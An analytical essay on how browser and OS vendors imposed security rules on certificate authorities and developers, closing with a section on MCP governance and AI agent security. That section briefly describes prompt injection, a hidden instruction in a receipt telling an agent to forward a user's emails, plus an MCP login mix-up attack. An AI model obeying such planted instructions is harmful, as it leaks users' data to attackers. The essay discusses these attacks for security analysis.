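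Google spread the removal over three versions of Chrome, listed in Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI*. Chrome 65 rejected certificates issued by Symantec's old systems after 1 December 2017. Chrome 66, in April 2018, rejected those issued before June 2016, which Google considered the most dangerous. Chrome 70 rejected the rest that October, for a small percentage of users at first and for everyone within several weeks. Companies could postpone the removal on their own computers until 1 January 2019, according to Google's *Distrust of the Symantec PKI* (2018).

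Site owners had to do much of the work, though they had done nothing wrong. Anyone who renewed a certificate through Symantec's old systems in the autumn of 2017 had to replace the new one too before Chrome 70 came out.

### Entrust

*Entrust in Trouble* (Ristić, 2024) described persistent technical problems going back to 2020 at Entrust, one of the oldest CAs. Nobody accused the company of a single spectacular failure, but a few hours after Ristić published this, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting Entrust's new certificates.

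Google requires a CA to bring Chrome's users more value than risk. In *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024), Google's Chrome team wrote that over six years Entrust had repeatedly broken the industry's rules and failed to make the improvements it had promised. Entrust's chief executive, Todd Wilkinson, told customers that the events had "no security implications", according to Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024*. Both statements could be true, because a CA can break rules for years without any attacker taking advantage, though only luck would then be keeping visitors to its customers' sites safe.

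Google was gentler on site owners this time. Chrome kept accepting Entrust certificates issued up to 11 November 2024 until they expired, so owners could switch to another CA at their next renewal. A CA could try to evade such a cut-off by backdating new certificates, as some had done before, so Chrome goes by the timestamp a certificate receives when it enters the public logs, which the CA cannot set itself.

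DigiCert told customers it hoped to win over that Apple and Mozilla had set their own cut-offs for Entrust later the same month. Entrust's public certificate business passed to Sectigo, another CA. In 2025 Google took similar action against Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary, according to SecurityWeek's *Chrome to Distrust Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock Certificates*.

### Four votes and an announcement

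CAs and browser makers write their common rules in the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body. A proposal needs the support of two thirds of the CAs that vote and a majority of the browser makers and other companies whose software relies on certificates. Members have voted four times on cutting the maximum lifetime of a certificate to about a year or less. One of those votes, in July 2020, confirmed a limit that Apple had already announced. The other three went like this:

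| Vote | Proposed limit | CAs for | CAs against | Browser side for | Browser side against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | About a year | 1 | 24 | 2 | 2 |
| September 2019 | About a year | 11 | 20 | 7 | 0 |
| April 2025 | 47 days by 2029 | 25 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

According to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 185* (2017), the only CA to vote for the ballot was Let's Encrypt, which already limited its certificates to 90 days.

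Sleevi proposed the 2019 change largely because certificates could be based on old information, as he argued in CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019). A CA could check that someone controlled a domain, reuse that check 825 days later, and issue a certificate good for another 825 days. Browsers might therefore be relying on a check four and a half years old. If the domain had changed hands since, the previous owner could still hold a valid certificate and impersonate the new owner.

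Entrust voted no. Its representative, Chris Bailey, called the security problems hypothetical and complained that nobody had produced a full analysis of the benefits (Bailey 2019, *Ballot SC22*). He also cited polls of website owners. Of the DigiCert customers who responded, 81 percent opposed the change and 70 percent used no automation to replace their certificates. CAs that expected to lose from the change ran these polls, but the automation figure still matters because, for most of those customers, a shorter certificate lifetime meant replacing certificates by hand more often.

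The proposal failed. At the Forum's meeting in Bratislava in February 2020, Clint Wilson of Apple announced that Apple would enforce the limit anyway by having its products reject any certificate issued from 1 September that lasted longer than 398 days. *Minutes of the F2F 49 Meeting in Bratislava, Slovakia, 19-20 February 2020* (CA/Browser Forum, 2020) records that a representative of the CA GlobalSign asked whether Apple would really block sites using such certificates, and Wilson replied that he assumed so but would check. A later message to the Forum's mailing list, *Apple's announcement on 1 year certs during F2F*, clarified that Apple would also treat a longer certificate as a violation of its policy, for which it could remove the CA altogether.

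Apple could act without anyone else's agreement because a site normally sends the same certificate to every visitor, and hardly any site owner would buy one that failed on iPhones. The strictest of the large browser makers therefore sets the limit for all of them.

Google adopted the same limit starting with Chrome 85 (Chromium's *Certificate Lifetimes*). Mozilla was preparing to do so whether or not the Forum approved the limit in a new vote, and its survey of the CAs in its root store found that all of them already planned to comply (Mozilla's *Reducing TLS Certificate Lifespans to 398 Days* (2020)). The Forum then passed the rule it had rejected the year before (Sectigo's *Root Causes 486* (2025)).

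In 2025 no CA voted against Wilson's proposal to cut the limit to 47 days in stages, although five abstained. GoDaddy and GlobalSign, which had voted no in both 2017 and 2019, now voted yes. They may have been persuaded, or they may have concluded that Apple would impose the change anyway. The CAs' business had also changed. SSL.com, which also voted yes, assures customers in *398-Day Browser Limit for SSL/TLS Certificates Begins September 1, 2020* that its annual billing stays the same however often they renew.

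The limit on certificate lifetimes fell to 200 days in March 2026. It will fall to 100 days on 15 March 2027 and 47 days on 15 March 2029. By then a CA will also have to repeat its check of a domain if the last one is more than 10 days old, according to CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025). The check behind a certificate will then be at most 57 days old, compared with four and a half years when the CAs rejected Sleevi's proposal. Let's Encrypt plans to limit the reuse of its checks to seven hours in 2028, Help Net Security reports.

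### 102 days' notice

On 3 December 2026 Google announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would stop trusting CAs that sign with ECDSA P-256 keys. P-256 is one of the most widely used methods of making digital signatures. If someone worked out a CA's P-256 private key from its public key, they could sign a certificate for any site without breaking into the CA's systems.

Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* gave only a general reason, which was to speed up the web's move to cryptography that quantum computers cannot break, "to reflect increased urgency". It did not say that anyone had broken P-256. The announcement came a day after the National Security Agency (NSA) warned about AI companies' discoveries. The NSA did not name the algorithms involved, and a joint statement with two other US government bodies said that the advances posed no immediate, widespread threat. Mozilla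 said that nobody had shared the findings with it, according to Infobae's *Chrome mostrará advertencia en páginas web con ciertos certificados de seguridad* (2026). Even another browser maker therefore could not judge whether the deadline was reasonable.

The change affects issuers with P-256 keys, which issued 27.5 percent of November's 629 million certificates, according to the French site ctlogs.dev, cited by Infobae. One of them, Google's own CA, began moving its customers to other keys the same day. Let's Encrypt signs with different keys and is unaffected. Owners of affected sites had 102 days to get a new certificate, and unlike Entrust's customers, they cannot wait for the old one to expire. Under the 200-day limit, a certificate from late November could otherwise have lasted until June.

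Browser makers had this kind of emergency in mind when they argued for shorter certificate lifetimes. Mozilla pointed out in 2020 that certificates relying on MD5, an older and weaker algorithm, had taken five years to eliminate because they could last that long. If the 47-day limit had already applied, every certificate in use on 3 December would have expired by 19 January. Once the CAs had switched keys, ordinary renewals would have replaced the rest of the affected certificates without most owners noticing.

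### Few deciders, many helpers

Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla cast all the browser-side votes in 2025, and Apple had already shown that a single browser maker could overrule the CAs. Google is also deciding which CAs may join first as the web moves to quantum-resistant certificates. It will maintain a separate root store for these certificates, and according to Google (2026) it planned to start with organisations that ran public certificate logs Chrome accepted before February 2026. Other CAs must wait until the third quarter of 2027. Google justifies this order by the first group's record of running reliable systems. That is a fair reason, but Google's own CA competes with the ones that are waiting.

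Shorter certificate lifetimes create work for server operators, who had no vote on the change. Suppose a small hospital has 30 servers and devices that cannot renew certificates automatically, and each renewal takes an hour. Renewals would take about 28 hours a year with 398-day certificates and about 233 hours, or nearly six working weeks, with 47-day certificates. The hospital would have to automate renewal or replace the equipment. Feisty Duck's *Certificate Lifetimes to Shrink to Just Forty Seven Days* called support for automatic renewal poor in 2025, even in Apache, one of the most common web servers.

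A CA that a browser stops trusting has nobody independent to appeal to. It can argue its case on the browser makers' public mailing lists, and Symantec won a longer transition that way, but the people who hear the argument work for the companies that made the decision. It could sue or complain to a competition regulator, but its customers would probably be gone before it got an answer. Companies can override Chrome's decision on their own computers by installing the CA's certificate. That helps their staff, but not members of the public who visit the websites of the CA's other customers.

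Browser makers reply that someone has to be able to refuse on users' behalf. Site owners choose and pay the CA, but visitors bear the risk if it is careless. Any trusted CA can sign for any name, so a visitor can be harmed by a CA that the site has never dealt with. Few visitors have heard of these companies. Browser makers sometimes have to refuse governments too. In 2019 Kazakhstan's government told people to install a state certificate that would have let it read their encrypted traffic, and Apple, Google and Mozilla made their browsers reject it.

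This is a strong argument for giving browser makers a veto, but a weaker one against having an outside panel review the veto afterwards. With such a review, Google could still block a dangerous CA at once, but it would have to defend the decision to the panel.

### Article 45

The most serious attempt to limit the veto came from the European Union. Under EU law, companies approved by a national supervisor can issue qualified website certificates, which state the legal identity of a site's owner. Browser makers gave these no special treatment, and in 2019 Chrome and Firefox stopped showing company names in the address bar for sites that had paid for extended validation. In June 2021 the European Commission proposed revising its digital identity regulation so that Article 45 would require browsers to recognise qualified certificates and display the owner's identity clearly.

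Supporters argued that someone about to pay an online pharmacy should be able to see which company runs it. They also objected to letting a few companies, most of them American, overrule the public supervisors who had already vetted the issuers.

Mozilla and hundreds of security researchers campaigned against the draft. They objected mainly that a browser forced to accept a CA could not protect its users from it. Any government able to pressure one approved CA could obtain a certificate for any website and read the traffic of people anywhere in the EU, and browser makers could not remove the CA without official agreement. The Commission denied that it wanted to make interception possible.

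Government approval had failed to protect users before. The Dutch government relied on the CA DigiNotar in 2011, when an intruder used DigiNotar's systems to issue hundreds of false certificates. Someone used one of them, for Google, to spy on people in Iran. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar within days of the discovery, and it went bankrupt that September.

The final regulation, in force since May 2024, is a compromise. Browser makers must recognise qualified certificates and show the identity they contain, and may not add requirements. If they have substantiated concerns about the security of particular certificates, they can take precautions, but they must notify the Commission and the national supervisor. The supervisor investigates and can ask them to stop. A recital, part of the law's introductory explanation, adds that browser makers remain free to choose how they secure and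 encrypt web traffic. On that reading, a browser could show the name from a qualified certificate while still requiring the site to have an ordinary certificate from a CA in its root store.

The browser makers thus kept most of the power they were defending, but less securely than before, because a recital guides the interpretation of a law and is not binding by itself. For qualified certificates, the EU also created an outside authority to review a browser maker's refusal, which Symantec and Entrust never had.

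## Why did some vendor pushes work and others fail?

Browser makers could end a certificate authority's business within months, and authorities that wanted to stay in the root stores usually complied. But Google tried for five years to remove third-party cookies from its own browser and failed, and Microsoft twice failed to make Internet Explorer protect people's privacy. Google also withdrew a defence against forged certificates after almost no website had used it. These four failures help explain why other pushes worked.

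### What market share buys

The judge in the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft found in 1999 that the company's share of operating systems for Intel-compatible PCs had been above 90 percent in every year of the previous decade. Its share was still above 90 percent from 2002 to 2004, when Microsoft halted Windows development to work on security and then released Service Pack 2.

Google started with a much smaller share. Counts of web traffic differ by several percentage points, but Chrome had roughly 50 percent of browsing worldwide in January 2017, when it first labelled HTTP pages with password forms. It had about 55 percent that October, when the label spread to HTTP pages where people typed, and about 60 percent in July 2018, when the label reached every HTTP page. Its share has since grown to about two thirds.

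Market share doesn't explain which pushes worked. Internet Explorer still had roughly 50 to 60 percent of browsing in 2010, when researchers found thousands of websites evading its cookie filter. Chrome had more users when Google gave up on removing third-party cookies than when it began labelling HTTP pages as not secure. Apple had less than a fifth of browsing in 2020, yet it made every CA follow its limit on certificate lifetimes.

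A developer's loss from not complying depends on how many of its customers use the platform and how much it loses on each of them. Suppose a shop sells $10,000 of goods a year through its website. If a browser used by 18 percent of its customers refuses to open the site, the shop loses $1,800 in sales. If a browser used by 50 percent of them shows a warning label that scares off one in 50 of those users, the shop loses $100. So refusal by a small vendor can hurt more than a mild warning from a large one.

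The developer will comply if the loss is greater than the cost of complying, unless it can find a cheaper way out.

### Internet Explorer 6 and the codes nobody checked

A cookie is information that a website gives a browser to store and send back later. A third-party cookie comes from a company other than the site on the screen, such as an advertising network with an advert on the page. If the network also has adverts on a shoe shop's site, it gets the same cookie back from both sites and can tell that the same person visited them.

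Internet Explorer 6, released in 2001, was designed to block the cookies of companies that treated personal data badly. It relied on the Platform for Privacy Preferences, a standard for describing a site's privacy practices in machine-readable form. A site could send a summary of three- and four-letter codes with each cookie. TEL, for example, meant telemarketing, and NID meant that the site collected nothing that identified anyone. By default the browser rejected third-party cookies that came without a summary, or whose summary showed that the site collected identifying data without offering people a choice.

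For *Token Attempt* (2010), Leon, Cranor and colleagues collected the summaries of 33,139 websites in August 2010 and used software to look for invalid, missing or contradictory codes. They found errors in 11,176, or 34 percent. Amazon's summary was the letters AMZN, which is not a code in the standard, and a year earlier Facebook's had been the word HONK.

Internet Explorer's default filter would have accepted 99 percent of the summaries, including Amazon's. It looked only for objectionable combinations of codes, ignored codes it did not recognise and did not check that the required ones were present, so even an empty summary would have passed.

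Site owners copied one another's workarounds. One blog post recommended a string of codes that would get a cookie past any privacy setting, and 4,360 of the sites used it. The researchers looked for written privacy policies at 30 of those sites. They found none at 15, and none of the policies at the other 15 matched the codes. Even Microsoft's support pages recommended an invalid string of codes to developers whose own cookies the filter was blocking by mistake, and 2,756 sites had adopted it.

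Some of the errors were innocent, such as swapped letters, and six domains that hosted many sites produced nearly 40 percent of them. But the count leaves out false summaries that used the codes correctly, because the researchers' software could not detect them.

Microsoft could have rejected malformed summaries, and Leon and colleagues expected that this would have reduced the errors they measured, but it would not have made the summaries true. A browser can check a certificate's signature, but it cannot see what an advertising network does with data on the network's servers. Only a regulator or a court could have punished a false summary. Regulators from several countries had agreed in 2002 that the declarations were legally binding, but by 2010 the US Federal Trade Commission had not brought a case over one.

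### Do Not Track

Do Not Track was simpler. The browser sent a signal with each request that the user did not want to be tracked, and the recipient decided how to respond.

Advertisers seemed willing to accept Do Not Track at first. The Digital Advertising Alliance, a coalition of media and marketing companies and trade associations, said its members had agreed at a White House event in February 2012 to honour the signal, as long as browsers did not send it by default. eWeek's *Microsoft Sets Do Not Track as Default in Internet Explorer 10* notes that Microsoft was a member. At the end of May, Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the signal by default.

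Brendon Lynch, Microsoft's chief privacy officer, called this a step towards "privacy by default". Stu Ingis, the alliance's lawyer, doubted that anyone would obey a command that was "not really a consumer choice" (both quoted in IAPP, 2012). In October the alliance told its members that they did not have to honour a signal that a browser had set automatically. The industry's enforcement bodies would not penalise companies for ignoring it either, according to MediaPost's *Self-Reg Group Allows Web Companies To Reject IE10 Do-Not-Track Requests*.

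*Ad industry body says IE10's Do Not Track setting is not appropriate* (The Next Web, 2012) reported the alliance's argument that an automatic signal represented "browser-manufacturer choice" and not the user's. The alliance had a point. Nearly everyone keeps default settings, so a signal that is on by default is weak evidence of what people want. But the same is true of a signal that is off by default, and advertisers readily treated the absence of a signal as permission.

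The default also meant that advertising networks had much more to lose by honouring the signal. If one visitor in 50 had switched it on, a network that obeyed it would have lost 2 percent of its audience for targeted adverts. Under Microsoft's default, the network would eventually have lost nearly everyone who used Internet Explorer, which still had about a third of browsing. Networks could ignore the signal without penalty, because nobody outside could see whether they had obeyed it and Internet Explorer did nothing to those that hadn't. Microsoft stopped turning the signal on by default in 2015.

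### Key pinning

Chrome could enforce key pinning without anybody's cooperation. Any trusted certificate authority (CA) can sign a certificate for any site, so Google built into Chrome a list of the keys to accept for Google's own sites. According to Entrust's *HTTP Public Key Pinning* (2017), these pins helped expose the attack on DigiNotar in 2011 and a certificate that the Turkish CA TURKTRUST had issued by mistake in 2012.

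Google could not keep such a list for the whole web. *Public Key Pinning Extension for HTTP* (Evans, Palmer and Sleevi, 2014) therefore defined a way for any site to send its own pins to browsers, which would remember them for a period the site chose. Palmer soon proposed marking HTTP pages as non-secure, and Sleevi later led Chrome's case against Symantec.

A local newspaper might pin its current key and a spare for 60 days, then lose both when its server fails. It can get a new certificate within minutes, but the browsers of everyone who visited in the past 60 days will accept only the old keys and will not open the site. The newspaper cannot send those browsers a correction because they cannot connect. An attacker who obtained a false certificate could also send visitors their own pins, causing those visitors' browsers to reject the real site.

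Ristić wanted pinning to succeed but worried in *Is HTTP Public Key Pinning dead?* (2016) that it was "too difficult and too dangerous to use". A scan that August found only 375 of the million most popular sites using it. Palmer cited that figure in *Intent To Deprecate And Remove*, his October 2017 proposal to remove the feature. He added that Edge and Safari had never supported it, and that site owners could not reliably predict which keys would work in every browser.

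Several people objected. One asked for patience, since a change like this might take 10 or 15 years to catch on. Phillip Hallam-Baker thought the low take-up unsurprising, because going offline would hurt most sites far more than losing confidentiality. Rick Byers was uneasy that Chrome would keep its built-in pins, which covered Google and a few other large organisations, while taking the feature away from everyone else. Google's *Deprecations and Removals in Chrome 67* still announced the removal, citing "very low adoption". In November 2019, Keeler (2019) announced in *intent to unship* that Firefox would drop it too.

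Google preferred the public certificate logs, where site owners can look for certificates they did not request. The logs reveal a false certificate only after a CA has issued it, and a small site may have nobody checking them. But pinning relied on millions of site owners taking on a risk, whereas logging put most of the work on CAs, which depended on Chrome for their business.

### Google's cookies and Google's adverts

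In the Chromium Blog post *Building a more private web* (2020), Google said it intended to remove third-party cookies from Chrome within two years. Some other browsers had already blocked them, which Google considered a blunt approach because it cut the income of sites that depended on advertising and encouraged tracking that was harder to block. Google wanted to build replacements first, under the name Privacy Sandbox. In one of these, Chrome would infer a few of a person's broad interests from recent browsing and share some of them with advertisers, without revealing which sites the person had visited.

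Google makes Chrome but also sells advertising, and its competitors used third-party cookies to recognise people across sites. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation in January 2021 after complaints, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

According to CMA (2025), the regulator feared that Google, which it thought likely to be dominant in UK browsers, could take tracking away from its competitors while keeping it for itself, and could use the tools inside Chrome to favour its own advertising services. The CMA thought even Google's announcements were likely to be an abuse of its position, because they created uncertainty about what would replace the cookies. In February 2022 the CMA accepted Google's promises to consult others, let regulators take part in the design and not discriminate against competitors.

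In tests between November 2023 and June 2024, publishers earned about 30 percent less per advert without third-party cookies, even with the replacements, according to the CMA's results as quoted by PPC Land. At that rate, a newspaper that earned $100,000 a year from adverts shown in Chrome would lose $30,000, whereas the hobby shop spent $40 worth of time on HTTPS. The loss might have been smaller if cookies had disappeared for everyone, because advertisers in the test could still spend their money on people who had cookies.

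In July 2024 Google decided to keep third-party cookies and ask people whether they wanted them. In April 2025 it dropped the plan to ask. Chavez (2025), in *Next steps for Privacy Sandbox and tracking protections in Chrome*, attributed the decision to disagreement among publishers, developers, regulators and advertisers, and to changes in technology and regulation since 2019. That October Google retired most of the replacements, citing their expected value and low adoption (Chavez, 2025, *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*). The CMA released Google from its promises the same day, although all fifteen respondents to its consultation opposed this, partly because Google could change its mind again.

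*The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* (Grib, Verna and colleagues, 2026) checked the 10,000 most popular websites every week for six months and found that use of most of Google's replacements for third-party cookies was falling well before Google retired them. About 75 percent of the sites still used ordinary third-party cookies. The only replacement that spread widely, to about half the sites, was a cookie that works separately on each site, which lets another company's chat window or shopping basket work without tracking people across the web.

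The CMA never forbade Google to remove the cookies, and it is impossible to say how much its scrutiny mattered compared with publishers' losses or Google's own interests. Regulators also wanted different things. AdExchanger reported that the UK's privacy regulator said it was "disappointed" when Google changed its plans.

Other browser makers could block third-party cookies because they did not also run an advertising business on Google's scale. Microsoft had faced a similar complaint over PatchGuard, but it resolved it by giving security companies an alternative. Google also offered advertisers an alternative, but they earned less with it.

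### How long the vendors waited

The figures for each vendor's time in the lead are approximate, because nobody records the day on which a platform becomes dominant.

| Push | Vendor had led its market for | The fix had existed for | Time since a public crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows development halt, 2002 | About 12 years | No single fix | Less than a year (Code Red, Nimda) |
| Firewall on by default, 2004 | About 14 years | 3 years, switched off | 1 year (Blaster) |
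| Chrome's first label on HTTP pages, 2017 | About 5 years | About 22 years | 3½ years (Snowden) |
| Chrome asks before any HTTP site, 2026 | About 14 years | About 31 years | 13 years (Snowden) |
| Internet Explorer 6 cookie filter, 2001 | About 3 years | Standard still unfinished | No particular crisis |
| Do Not Track by default, 2012 | Losing its lead to Chrome | Standard still unfinished | No particular crisis |
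| Key pinning for any site, about 2015 | About 3 years | New, though Chrome had built-in pins by 2011 | 4 years (DigiNotar) |
| Removal of third-party cookies, announced 2020 | About 8 years | Replacements not yet built | No particular crisis |

The successful pushes relied on technology that already worked, while the failed ones relied on unfinished designs. Windows XP had included a firewall since its release, and HTTPS dates from the mid-1990s. By contrast, the standard behind Microsoft's cookie codes was not published until 2002, after the release of the browser that depended on it.

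People don't adopt a fix just because it has been available for a long time. HTTPS was about twenty years old before free, automatic certificates made it practical for most small sites.

A crisis can speed up a decision that the vendor is able to carry out. Gates sent his memo four months after Nimda. But DigiNotar's collapse did not persuade site owners to pin their keys, and Apple shortened certificate lifetimes without a crisis.

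### The conditions compared

The table compares the pushes on seven possible conditions for success, with three that worked on the left and the four that failed on the right. UAC counts as a success because developers changed their programs, even though it was a poor warning. "Control" means the vendor could make non-compliance visible or stop something from working.

| Condition | UAC | HTTPS warnings | Certificate limit | IE6 cookie filter | Do Not Track | Key pinning | Third-party cookies |
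|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of what users see | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Compliance a machine can check | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Cheap compliance | Partly | Yes, from 2015 | Yes, for CAs | Partly | No | No | No |
| Vendor's own interest | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weak | Mixed | Weak | Mixed |
| Staged pressure | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Planned |
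| Rivals agreed or were weak | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Browsers yes, advertisers no |
| Preceding crisis | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |

Do Not Track lacked all seven, except that Microsoft had some interest in offering more privacy than Google did. With the cookie filter, Microsoft had control and weak rivals but no way to check whether sites' codes were true, and lying took less work than writing an accurate summary. Pinning was easy to check but dangerous for the sites that used it, and Chrome didn't penalize sites that didn't use it.

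Third-party cookies are the hardest case to explain with the table, because Chrome could have blocked them all in a single update. Automated checks could only partly show whether tracking had stopped, since companies can recognise people by other means. The larger difficulties were that blocking the cookies would cost publishers money and that Google competed with the companies it was restricting.

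DEP and ASLR show why a vendor's control over what users see matters. Both took little effort to adopt and were easy to check, and Microsoft wanted developers to use them, but many developers ignored them because customers could not see the difference.

Applying pressure in stages seems useful but not essential. Vista's prompts arrived all at once and still changed developers' behaviour, although customers disliked them so much that Microsoft softened them in the next version. Google's gradual push for HTTPS avoided that kind of backlash but left people exposed for years.

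The row on the vendor's own interest is the least reliable, because a company that gives up looks half-hearted afterwards, however committed it was at the time. If Google had removed third-party cookies in 2022, the same facts could have supported a "Yes" in that row, because its competitors would have lost more than it did.

### Did dominance help, or only cause the delay?

Anderson's account suggests that vendors neglect security while they compete for developers and can demand it once they have won, which makes dominance a condition for success. The timing also fits the explanation that dominance delays security, because a vendor whose customers have no alternative loses little by postponing it. On this reading, Microsoft's dominance made Windows safer ten years later than it could have been, and the company acted only because of worms, government complaints and its hopes for .NET.

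The behaviour of Microsoft's customers supports this. Few companies left IIS after Gartner's advice, and the Air Force complained loudly and then signed a larger contract. Browser history supports it too. Internet Explorer held almost the entire market after 2001, and Microsoft took five years to release the next version. When Google began pressing for HTTPS in 2014, Chrome accounted for less than half of browsing and still had to compete for users.

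Google's recent behaviour fits this explanation less well. Chrome's lead over other browsers was safe by 2026 and no new crisis forced Google to act, yet it still risked annoying users by asking them a question before every HTTP site. Google may only have been finishing something it had begun under competition, or the risk may have become small because so few people would see the question.

Both explanations could be right. Dominance gave Microsoft the power to change other companies' software but took away much of its reason to hurry, until the worms gave it a new one. By Anderson's logic, a vendor would wait until it dominated its market before making demands, but the other explanation implies that a vendor that waits may never make them.

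### Seven cases are not many

With so few cases, some conditions will fit by luck. If each entry in the table were decided by a coin toss, a given condition would have a one in eight chance of being present in all three successes, and there would be about a 61 percent chance of this happening for at least one of the seven conditions. Four conditions are present in all three, which is more than chance would usually produce. But the entries are judgements by someone who knows how each story ended, and a reader could reasonably change several of them.

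The cases are not independent, because Microsoft and Google account for six of the seven and some of the same engineers worked on both HTTPS warnings and key pinning.

Three of the four failures concern privacy, where a vendor's change can reduce third-party developers' income. A newspaper that adopts HTTPS can still sell the same adverts to the same readers, and it benefits a little because HTTPS protects both it and its readers from outsiders who might alter its pages. Blocking tracking cookies protects readers from the newspaper's own business partners, which takes away part of what the newspaper sells. We may therefore learn little from the privacy failures about pushes that don't affect developers' income. Key pinning is the only security failure, and one case cannot establish much.

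The largest gap in the evidence is the companies that nobody studies. If Anderson is right, some vendors lost their markets because they were strict with developers too early. They never became platform vendors on the scale of Microsoft or Google, so they are missing from both the successes and the failures.

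## Who could force secure defaults on AI agent tools?

Microsoft and Google already had large shares of their markets when they pressed other companies to improve security. The market for AI agents is newer, and one argument is that a company there can lead its competitors without dominating them if it cares about safety and builds tools that many others use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the obvious candidate. It says safety research is a major reason it exists, and in November 2024 it released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that connects AI applications to tools and data.

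### What Anthropic has claimed

Anthropic's own statements are more modest than that. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic expected that if making advanced AI safe turned out to be difficult but possible, its main contribution would be identifying the risks and finding and propagating "safe ways to train powerful AI systems". That was a hope about training methods, published 20 months before MCP.

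In his notes page *Anthropic*, Andy Matuschak found the essay unpersuasive, partly because it did not discuss how other companies would react. He asked whether other labs would take any notice of safety work that Anthropic published, and why they would. He also thought that everyone involved would have enormous incentives to speed up AI development.

Anthropic came closer to the claim in August 2025 with *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*, which it hoped would "help establish emerging standards". One of the framework's examples was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can read the files in the folder where it starts but by default must ask before it changes any code or systems. Competitors can copy a default like that, but, as with Microsoft's SDL, it would be hard to tell whether they got the idea from Anthropic.

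The argument is stronger for MCP. In *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it made MCP an open standard so that developers could build security into shared infrastructure once, instead of patching each product separately. It added that open protocols make companies compete on the quality and safety of their agents rather than on who controls the connections. But it also wrote that the security of agents "cannot be achieved by any single company working alone".

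### One protocol for nearly everyone

Suppose someone asks an agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent runs inside an AI application, formally called the host in MCP. The client is the part of the host that sends requests to servers, though people often call the whole application the client. The company that makes the expense software runs an MCP server, which sends the client a list of its tools and their descriptions. The language model reads the descriptions and picks a tool for submitting expenses, the client sends the request, and the server returns the result. If the hotel cost more than the traveler's employer allows, the server returns an error, and the model reads it and chooses what to do next.

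The model may also read text that an attacker wrote. In an attack called prompt injection, a receipt could contain a hidden instruction to forward the traveller's last ten emails to a stranger, and a vulnerable model might follow it. A simple chatbot might leak some of the conversation, but Microsoft warned in 2025 that an agent with MCP tools could run the attacker's code on the user's computer.

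Competitors adopted MCP quickly. In December 2025, the Model Context Protocol project (2025) counted 10,000 active servers and more than 97 million downloads a month of its official libraries, the code developers use to build clients and servers. Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and the programming tools Cursor and Visual Studio Code supported it.

Whoever controls a shared protocol can fix a flaw in many products at once. The version of MCP released in July 2026 does this for mix-up attacks. Suppose an agent is connected to a company calendar and a server run by an attacker, each with its own login service. The attacker confuses the client about which login service has just replied, so the client sends the attacker a login code for the calendar. The new version requires clients to check a field naming the service that sent the reply. According to McCaffrey (2026), in *MCP Graduates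 to Enterprise Infrastructure*, this prevents all attacks of this kind.

However, a client that skips the check will still work with its servers, and its users won't notice. Windows developers neglected ASLR under the same conditions. Official libraries can do the check automatically, but not for clients whose developers wrote their own code or never updated the libraries.

### Who can refuse what

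In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the nonprofit Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) names Block and OpenAI as the other co-founders, with Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the supporters. The MCP team told its users that "little changes". The foundation's board decides on budgets, members and new projects but leaves technical decisions to each project's maintainers.

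Under the Model Context Protocol's governance rules as of December 2026, two lead maintainers can veto any decision, and they appoint the core maintainers who steer the specification. The lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, both worked at Anthropic when the Model Context Protocol project (2026) announced Delimarsky's promotion in April. The maintainers at the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026) that month also included engineers from Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI. Maintainers hold their seats as individuals, so a lead maintainer who left Anthropic for a competitor could keep the role. Only the lead maintainers can propose changes to these rules, and at least four of the six other core maintainers must agree.

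Anthropic's employees therefore have more formal power over MCP than the donation might suggest. But their veto covers only changes to the specification. They can't stop anyone from running an unsafe server, and the open licence lets competitors copy the specification and alter it. Apple could overrule the certificate authorities because iPhones would enforce its limit, and the closest equivalent to the iPhone for agents is the client.

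| Who | What they control | How others can get around them |
|---|---|---|
| MCP's lead maintainers | The specification and the official libraries | Ignore a rule, or copy the protocol and change it |
| Client makers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft | Which servers the client will use, and which actions need approval | Use another client |
| Operators of directories | Which servers people can find there | List the server elsewhere, or connect to it by hand |
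| Microsoft, through Windows | Which servers agents can find through Windows, and what those servers can reach | Change a setting, or have the client start the server itself |
| Employers | Which servers their staff can use at work | Use a personal computer |

The table omits browser makers because they can influence only agents that work through a browser, for example by clicking on web pages.

Clients already have most of the controls they would need to force secure defaults. In Claude, people can choose whether each action always runs, needs approval or never runs, and company administrators can decide which servers their staff connect to. Anthropic admits that people sometimes tune out repeated requests for approval, as many Vista users did. It therefore gave Claude Code a mode that shows the user the whole plan before any work starts, so they can consider it once instead of answering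 dozens of separate requests.

Directories are less consistent. Anthropic reviews the servers in its directory against its security and safety standards. But OX Security, in *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, reported that 9 of the 11 directories it tried had accepted a malicious test listing. A developer rejected by a careful directory can easily find another that will accept the server. An unsafe certificate authority can't do this, because it needs every major browser to accept it.

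### How large a share would a client need?

Nobody has a settled measure of each agent client's share of use, whereas web traffic counts put Chrome at about 50 percent of browsing when it first labelled HTTP pages. The MCP project's list of clients did not include user numbers. The project's download figures show how widely developers use the protocol, but one developer's automated systems may download the same library hundreds of times, and the figures don't show which client people prefer.

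At least five companies make widely known clients, and one server can work with all of them. By contrast, Windows had over 90 percent of its market when Microsoft released Service Pack 2, so a program that failed there had few customers elsewhere.

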